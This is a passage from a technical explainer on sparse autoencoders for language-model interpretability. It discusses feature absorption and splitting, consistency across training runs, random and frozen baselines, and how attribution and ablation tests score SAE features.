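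The L1 penalty favours the dictionary in the bottom row, although the network in this example uses the one above it. In the favoured dictionary, the "dog" feature stays off for labradors because the labrador feature already includes everything about being a dog. Researchers call this absorption, and in trained SAEs they have found, for example, a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short".

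Dorrell proves more generally that if one feature is active only when another is, the two cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary unless their directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore removes the hierarchy, either through absorption or through splitting, where narrower features replace the broad one and divide up its cases. So the absence of a general "dog" feature in an SAE isn't evidence that the network lacks one.

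The penalty can also split one variable into two features. Dorrell shows that, with a small penalty and non-negative coefficients, the best dictionary represents a quantity that varies along a single line with one feature if the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time. Otherwise, it uses two features pointing in opposite directions. Pairs like this appear in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. A reader who labels the two features separately may be labeling two halves of the same variable.

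Features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. With enough features, the best solution gives a separate feature to every ray of data from the offset b, except for points so close to b that they aren't worth encoding. A smaller SAE might have a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one has separate features for its digits and letters. The number of features therefore reflects the dictionary size the researcher chose.

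Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million feature pairs violated it on the kind of web text used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, or to code. The test supports the theory as an account of what SAEs learn, but passing it reveals little about GPT-2, because the objective pushes any well-trained dictionary to pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can pass without being the best one.

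### Experiments with known features

Researchers can directly test whether SAEs recover true features by choosing the features, generating data from them, and checking whether an SAE trained on that data learns them.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues designed a training method that sets a target for how often each feature should be active, instead of using an L1 penalty or a fixed k. The algorithm lowers a feature's encoder offset cⱼ when the feature is active more often than its target, and raises it when the feature is almost never active. The researchers prove that a version with a single target recovers all the true features when the data are sparse sums that meet certain conditions.

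The method depends on choosing suitable target frequencies. A feature with a given target mainly learns concepts that occur about that often, so a single target can miss rare concepts or fail to handle common ones. The practical version therefore splits the features into groups with different targets. Experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B used ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. Lowering the highest target to 5% increased the reconstruction error, probably because frequent concepts no longer had a suitable group.

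With the default settings, the method matched TopK's trade-off between error and sparsity, and its features were more consistent between runs. Features trained with an L1 penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Qwen's true features are unknown, so the experiment used consistency as a proxy for recovery. The recovery proof covers artificial data and the single-target version of the method.

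Plascencia (2026) reports a much more pessimistic result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. He generated data from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most eight active at a time, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty across ten settings. The settings varied in penalty strength, dictionary size (256 or 512 features), and the share of features arranged in pairs like dog and labrador.

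Reconstruction was almost perfect. Half the squared error averaged at most 0.0056 per sample in any setting, whereas an SAE that always returned zero would average roughly 5 to 9. But none of the 200 runs recovered the whole dictionary. A true feature counted as recovered if it had its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95. By that measure, the runs recovered 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.42%, and only 44 runs recovered any. The highest recovery rate was 3.6%, with the larger dictionary.

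Longer training didn't help. In the most promising setting for the smaller dictionary, Plascencia doubled the number of updates, and the typical cosine between a true feature and its closest match moved from 0.727 to 0.729. He trained 3,300 more SAEs across a wider range of settings with a faster, more common procedure. None recovered the dictionary, but a third of them had only 128 features, too few to recover it.

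The SAEs failed because they reached low error with codes that were not really sparse. The learned codes were between 10 and 28 times as dense as the true ones, and in every setting the average code used at least 75 features to describe a point in 64 dimensions. With that many features, many different dictionaries can rebuild the data. The result therefore applies less strongly to a TopK SAE with a small k, which has to rebuild each activation from far fewer features. Plascencia also tested only the basic L1 design and only one random set of true features.

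For two nested features, the theory of optimal dictionaries predicts the solution in the bottom row of the labrador table, with one learned direction for the combination. No such direction appeared in any of his runs, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. A theory of the best dictionary may therefore fail to describe the dictionary that training finds, because the simple encoder or the path of training leads to a different one. But GPT-2's SAE satisfied Dorrell's condition, so how far the theory applies seems to depend on the data and the training set-up.

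### Other assumptions, other features

SAEs normally encode each token's activation separately, using a few active directions. If we replace these assumptions, the same activations give different features.

Some of what a model represents, such as the topic of a passage, should change slowly. Suppose the activations in a passage alternate between (1, 1) and (1, −1). A sparse dictionary has a direction for each, so one feature is active at a time, with a coefficient of 1.41. Another dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two of its features are active at a time, with coefficients that add up to 2, but the coefficient of (1, 0) stays at 1 throughout the passage.

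Suppose we add a penalty of μ times the squared change in the code from one token to the next. The squared change is 4 for the sparse dictionary and 2 for the other, so the total penalties are 1.41 + 4μ and 2 + 2μ. When μ is above about 0.29, the second dictionary has the lower total. It has a steady feature, which a researcher might well label as the topic. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error for any μ. Assuming smoothness is reasonable for topics, but it would distort a feature that really switches on and off, such as one for punctuation.

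We can also split each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Suppose one activation is (4, 0) and the next is (4, 3). An ordinary SAE can describe the later one with a single feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6). If we predict that each activation will repeat the one before, the new part is (0, 3), and the feature points along (0, 1). Adding the prediction back rebuilds the activation exactly. But the feature's direction depends on the predictor. If we predict half of the previous activation instead, the new part is (2, 3), which points in a third direction. To treat either split as a step in the network's computation, we would need evidence that the network itself makes that prediction.

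A concept may not be a single direction. For example, a layer might store the time of day as a position on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A dictionary with four directions spaced 90° apart can rebuild every point on the circle from at most two of them, and this remains true if all four are rotated by the same angle. If all times are equally common, the coefficients add up to 1.27 on average whatever the rotation, so the L1 penalty is the same as well as the error. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and here neither the error nor the penalty determines where the patches should go. A larger dictionary would lower the penalty by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, perhaps with features that look like "early morning" and "late morning".

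We could instead treat the whole circle as one feature whose value is an angle. This feature would reconstruct the same activations, and it would be the better description if later layers computed "three hours later" by rotating around the circle. If those layers only detected whether it was morning, a single direction might describe what they use just as well.

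## Tests of sparse autoencoders on language models: repeated training and random controls

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against, but researchers can still test an SAE in two ways. They can retrain it from different starting weights to see whether the same features come back. They can also replace the language model, or part of the SAE, with something random and see whether the scores fall.

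### Matching the features of two SAEs

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE has no special connection with feature 12 in another. Researchers compare the directions instead, using the cosine similarity

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

We could match each feature to the most similar one in the other SAE, but then two features may have the same partner. Suppose the similarities are:

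| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (1.65, against 1.00 for the alternative).

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compute this assignment twice, once from the decoder's directions and once from the encoder's detectors. They call a feature shared if both assignments give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, and an orphan otherwise. The cut-off is a choice, but chance can't explain matches above it. In the 768 dimensions of a small model like Pythia-160M, a random direction will almost never have a cosine above 0.2 with any of 32,000 others.

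### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, shared 30%.

The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more runs were compared. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

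Many orphans were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying which passages activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description that scored 0.56. A single training run can therefore miss a feature with a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

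Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, and that a good choice of SAE can make it high. Instead of counting matches above a threshold, they average the absolute cosine over all m pairs in the best one-to-one assignment π:

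consistency = (1/m) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK (keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

An average cosine of 0.82 measures how similar the paired features are, not what fraction of features the SAEs share. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.64, the average would be 0.82, but only half the features would pass the 0.7 threshold.

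Here TopK SAEs were more consistent than L1 SAEs, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. One reason is that the L1 SAEs on Pythia had more dead features, which are almost never active. Their directions don't match between runs, so they lower the average. Song and colleagues also chose, for each SAE type, the settings that gave the highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that fewer active features mean more overlap. The studies also used different layers and dictionary sizes, so they don't show which type is more repeatable.

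Song and colleagues support their consistency measure with artificial data, where the true features are known. Consistency usually rose and fell with the recovery of those features, but not always. When the SAE had 160 features and the data only 80, recovery was 0.95 but consistency was 0.77, because different runs could learn different near-duplicates of the same true feature. Low consistency therefore does not prove that the features are wrong.

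In another test, an SAE with 80 features had a recovery score of 0.74 when there were 800 true features in 20 dimensions. With so many directions in so few dimensions, even 80 random directions would score about 0.67. High scores by chance are a much smaller concern in the language models, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Features that are active more often reappear more reliably when training is repeated. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 among the rarest features and 0.96 among the most common.

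### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what distinguishes the features that come back from those that don't. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and gave every feature in a chosen run a reappearance rate:

rate = (other runs with a feature at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / (all other runs)

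They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average rate was about 75%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups' importance by setting some features' coefficients to zero and passing the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction error and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing far fewer stable features worsened both much more. The stable group therefore carries most of the information that the later layers need. Because the test removed features in groups,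 it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses each stable direction as a separate variable.

Automatically generated descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable features. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

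An unstable feature might be noise, or each run might be describing the same part of the activation space with different directions. Take these two dictionaries:

- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
- (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest cosine between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space, so a researcher who compares those spaces instead of counting matching features will find no difference.

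Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features in other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. The researchers then built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had an average reappearance rate of about 0.25, even though the SAEs captured the plane.

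The explanation is plausible but incomplete. By a standard measure of effective dimension, GPT-2's unstable features still spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the shared region is large. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may produce some of the instability.

They also collected the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some of its features moved towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests those directions help reconstruction and are not just mistakes.

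### Ordered features and dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers can also make features more repeatable by ordering them. Gerasimov and colleagues report that consistency improves with the method from *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), which trains an SAE so that the first few features alone give a good reconstruction, adding the next few improves it, and so on.

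A two-dimensional example shows how ordering the directions can make the solution unique. Suppose the activations have variance 4 along (1, 0) and variance 1 along (0, 1), with no correlation, and that coefficients can be negative. Any two perpendicular directions then reconstruct the data perfectly. If the first direction must also reconstruct the data as well as possible by itself, it has to be (1, 0), which leaves an error of 1, compared with 2.5 for (1, 1)/√2. But this rule selects (1, 0) because it has the most variance, and the network's next layer might still use (1, 1)/√2.

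Nesting features doesn't guarantee consistency either. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features, scored only 0.63 on Pythia in Song and colleagues' comparison, well below TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues got more stable features by training a TopK SAE to reconstruct well at several values of k. Only 2.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for ordinary TopK, but it explained slightly less of the variance (87.6% against 89.2%).

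All these comparisons hold the dictionary size fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs of different sizes do not share one set of basic units. Paulo and Belrose mention the splitting of features as dictionaries grow, and evidence that a second "meta" SAE can break an SAE's features down further. A small dictionary may therefore lack features that a larger one contains, and the larger one's features may not be basic either. Retraining at the same size can't reveal this problem, because every run has the same number of features.

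### Why agreement would not show that the model uses a feature

If every run returned the same dictionary, we would know that the data and training procedure determine it, but the language model might still compute with different variables.

One reason is that every run has the same training objective. In the dogs and labradors example, the L1 penalty is lower for a dictionary that the network does not use, so runs that all minimised the objective would agree on the wrong dictionary. Delisle and Tan saw something similar in GPT-2, where an added penalty made the same tilted features recur across runs but did not correct the tilt in most of them.

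The objective also does not depend on what later layers use, so a feature for the length of the current word could appear in every run even if no later layer used it.

Researchers can accidentally make SAEs agree by starting them from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. In the extreme case, two SAEs whose directions never move from the same random starting point would agree perfectly without having learned any directions.

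Song and colleagues agree that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness. Consistency is mostly useful for casting doubt on features. If a feature disappears when we change the seed, we shouldn't treat it as one of the model's basic variables without other evidence.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did for SAEs what Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps, which was to replace the trained network with a random one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

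- the trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, in each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation.

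For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgements.

In the larger models, features of the random networks scored about as well on interpretability as features of the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The control scored near chance on interpretability and was usually much harder to reconstruct.

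One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the share π(v) of its total activation that fell on each token v, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v)

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It tended to stay low in the random models, because many features responded to one or a few tokens.

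They also measured how much worse the model's next-token predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This score is meaningful only for the trained model, since a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE.

A possible explanation for the similar scores is that the text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

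Wx = (WD)z

The sparse code z is the same even though the directions have changed. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues found in small experiments can make the outputs look even sparser. They did not establish which effect matters more.

A description such as "active on the word Paris" can be accurate for a feature of a random network, because random networks also respond differently to different words. A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that the network learned something, even when the description is accurate. The score may distinguish trained from random networks better in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which it clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and other work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

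Training SAEs repeatedly can also distinguish a random network from a trained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that recurred across runs collapsed, although automatic descriptions could still score highly. Stability is therefore a useful extra check, but it can't show that the trained GPT-2 uses the recurring features.

### A test with 3,200 known features

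Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and tested the SAE itself. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

| | Variance explained | True features recovered |
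|---|---|---|
| All features equally common: TopK | not stated in the text | 99.9% |
| All features equally common: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |
| Some features much rarer: TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Some features much rarer: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found, with a cosine above 0.8, only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did so well because its strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

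The data with rarer features are more like real text, but they make the low recovery rates look worse than they are. Each feature's probability of being active ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for over half of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common features. Missing the others adds little reconstruction error, so minimising this error does little to help any method find them. But three of the four SAE types also failed when all features were equally common, where this explanation doesn't apply.

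The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network. The researchers also ran the SAEs on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the most.

### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting the training of an ordinary SAE:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
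- Frozen encoder: the detectors are random and never change. The activation thresholds and the dictionary directions still learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They chose the soft-frozen version because one SAE in ordinary training explained most of the variance while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

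The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. To test interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature and use the description to predict which passages activated it. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on it. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French.

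The headline results are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of these. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs, are less even:

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
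| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder also did nearly as well as full training. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can move the feature to

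d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with f. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random starting point lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is practically zero. That rules out an exact match, but a partial match of 0.6 is available for every feature.

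In their favour, stricter limits lowered the scores surprisingly little. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the largest such partial match falls to 0.31, yet the soft-frozen SAE still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

The frozen decoder control also has a learned part, its encoder. Probing and interpretability depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so training can produce a feature that detects positive reviews even if its dictionary direction is random. The frozen encoder is therefore a stronger control for these two tests. Its probing score of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 of random guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of features, some will separate the two groups of texts by chance.

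An edit that does nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. Against that baseline, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor, and only the soft-frozen version equals full training. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the test hardly distinguished between the SAEs. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

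Fully trained SAEs also outperformed the frozen versions more often than the word "match" implies. They were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. With only three runs of each, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

The experiments show that a good score on these tests isn't enough to establish that a dictionary's features are true, because an SAE with random or nearly random parts can score almost as well. The features of trained SAEs may still be meaningful, since a dictionary of true features might get the same scores. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately. A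 large gap would show that training the part frozen in the baseline improved the score, but the researcher would still have to show that the language model uses what the SAE learned.

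## How attributions and sparse autoencoder features are compared

Researchers use an SAE to divide an activation into units, and an attribution method to score units they already have. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) combines the two for image classifiers, using dictionary learning to define concepts and standard attribution methods to measure how the output responds to each concept instead of each pixel. A score can therefore be correct for its unit even if the unit plays no part in the mechanism.

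### Scoring the features of an SAE

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this combination to study how Pythia-70M picks the right form of a verb. They ran the model on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured m, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They wanted to know how m for the singular sentence would change if one SAE feature took its value from the plural sentence. Running the model again for every feature would be slow, so they estimated the change from a gradient:

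change in m ≈ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) · (∇m · dᵢ)

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the feature's coefficients in the singular and plural sentences, dᵢ is its direction, and ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. This estimate was too low in some early layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, as in integrated gradients. They kept the features with large scores, scored the connections between them similarly, and drew the result as a circuit.

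*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating high scores of this kind as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. It adds that the nodes of such a graph come from the interpreter's training procedure, whereas neurons are part of the network's architecture.

In the formula, the gradient comes from the model, while the directions and coefficients come from the SAE. If we set each feature to zero instead of its plural value, the estimated contributions add up to ∇m · Dz. Any two dictionaries that rebuild the activation exactly with the same offset have the same Dz and therefore the same total, so the total can't be used to choose between them.

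### The two dictionaries again

Suppose one dictionary is {v} and the other is {d₊, d₋}, where d₊ and d₋ are each at 60° to v. The output is 2v·x, and the activation is x = v.

| Dictionary | Code | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {v} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {d₊, d₋} | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores when the baseline is zero, because the output is linear. Both maps are correct, although one has a single important feature and the other has two that matter equally.

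Ablating d₊ leaves the activation at d₋, which is ½v − (√3/2)u. Every activation in the data lies on the line through v, so this ablation tests the network on an activation that it never normally has. The result can still be useful if two accounts of the later layers predict different outputs there. Compare these networks:

- Network G: 2v·x
- Network H: relu(2d₊·x) + relu(2d₋·x)

G and H both output 2a for any activation a·v with a positive, and both have the gradient scores in the table. But at d₋, G outputs 1 and H outputs 2, so ablating d₊ from v halves G's output and leaves H's unchanged. This shows that H's later layers read the two tilted directions separately. If the later layers are linear, as in G, the ablation only confirms the gradient scores, and we have to look at the earlier layers. If switching off one component there moves the activation from v to d₋, the network writes d₊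 separately.

Records of ordinary activations can't replace this experiment. We could add c(u·x) to G's output, for any number c, without changing its output on the data, because u·x is always zero there. Ablating d₊ would then change the output by −1 − 0.87c, which can be any number. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an edit moves activations on average in a direction in which the data never vary, the data alone can't determine either the size or the sign of its effect, unless we restrict the functions that the later layers might compute.

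In their experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. This is partly because the samples were small. Each comparison group had at most 11 prompts, and so at most ten directions of variation. Guo and colleagues note that a larger sample might vary in more directions. The proof also doesn't limit someone who has the model, because they can calculate the gradient or make the edit.

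Guo and colleagues did both on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Gradients of the model's own output correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. Predictions based on how the feature and the output vary together across prompts were right in only 17–35%. Those predictions used only the feature's activation at the last token, so they implied no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt, which probably explains many of the misses.

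One example, picked after the results were known, shows how far the two rankings can differ. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that varied most clearly with the answer barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd by the same measure raised it to 0.403.

### Do SAE features combine more simply than other directions?

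H's output depends on whether d₊ and d₋ are both present, so we can't predict it by adding up their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) compares coordinate systems using this kind of departure from addition.

Suppose an activation is (1, 1, 1) and the later layers compute relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) + relu(x₃). We can divide the activation into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each piece alone gives an output of 1, and all three together give 3. We can also divide it into (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each of these pieces alone gives 4/3, so their separate outputs add up to 4, but the output for all three together is still 3.

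For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 SAE features with the largest coefficients, kept random subsets of them, and recorded the model's behaviour. They then fitted the behaviour as a sum of the features' individual effects and calculated the share of the variation that the best fit left unexplained. They repeated this after randomly rotating the features' contributions within the same space, keeping the total unchanged.

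They tested six behaviours in each of three models, and the SAE features left less unexplained than the rotations in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the SAE features typically left 2% unexplained and the rotations left 12%.

This is evidence that the SAE's directions suit the later layers better than arbitrary directions in the same space. But random rotations are a weak baseline, and comparing against a second SAE from another training run would be a harder test. The test also can't distinguish one choice of coordinates from another when the later layers are linear, as in G. And a mechanism doesn't have to be additive. In a network that computes XOR from two separate variables, the effect of one variable depends on the other, so a low additivity score wouldn't show that we had chosen the wrong variables.

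### Deletion, insertion and steering

Researchers have several standard tests for whether scores match what a model does. They apply to input features and SAE features alike.

| Test | What researchers change | Result that supports the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove features one by one, highest score first | The output falls quickly |
| Insertion | Start with no features and add them, highest score first | The output rises quickly |
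| Comprehensiveness | Remove the top k features together | The output falls a lot |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top k features | The output falls very little |
| Ablation | Set one feature to zero or to its average | The change matches the score |
| Steering | Add a multiple of one feature's direction | The change matches the score |

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can give opposite results. In the redundant model x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, x₁ passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because x₂ can replace it. In the model x₁x₂, x₁ passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test, because the model needs both features.

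Deletion can't separate our two dictionaries for G. The output falls from 2 to 0 in one step with {v} and from 2 to 1 to 0 with the tilted pair. If we plot the output against the share of features removed and join the points with straight lines, the area under both curves is 1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that attribution methods can also tie on such tests. When the concepts come from a network's second-to-last layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and a method called RISE all achieve the best possible deletion and insertion scores.

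Marks and colleagues measured something close to sufficiency. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes were enough for more than half of the performance when the nodes were features, compared with about 1,500 when they were neurons. In a second test, which removed the circuit and kept everything else, removing only a few features destroyed the performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

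The comparison somewhat favours the SAE features, because the graph also includes nodes for the SAE's reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error nodes from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model. The circuit they explain in words, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", is also much less complete than the headline result suggests. They used a strict threshold to keep it readable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

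Researchers also have to decide what "removing" a feature means. Marks and colleagues set features to their average values. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) argues for setting sparse features to zero, because a feature is non-zero only when it moves the activation away from its mean. This argument is reasonable for a feature that varies independently, but setting one of a tilted pair to zero still produces an activation that never occurs.

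### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the missing part can matter to the model. For Marks and colleagues' SAEs it was 1–15% of the variance. Write the activation as

h = b + Dz + e

where e is the reconstruction error. To change the code from z to z′ and nothing else, we keep e:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The offset b and the error e cancel, so we only add the decoded change to the original activation. If we use b + Dz′ instead, we also remove e and measure the combined effect of both changes.

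Suppose the activation is (1, 0.3) and the later layers output h₁ + 10h₂, which is 4. The SAE has one feature, with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 1, so the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is (0, 0.3). Setting the feature to zero and keeping the error gives (0, 0.3), and the output falls from 4 to 3. Dropping the error as well gives (0, 0), and the output falls to 0. Three quarters of that drop comes from removing the error, not the feature. Running the same procedure without editing the feature can reveal this mistake, because keeping the error leaves the output at 4, while using only the reconstruction lowers it to 1.

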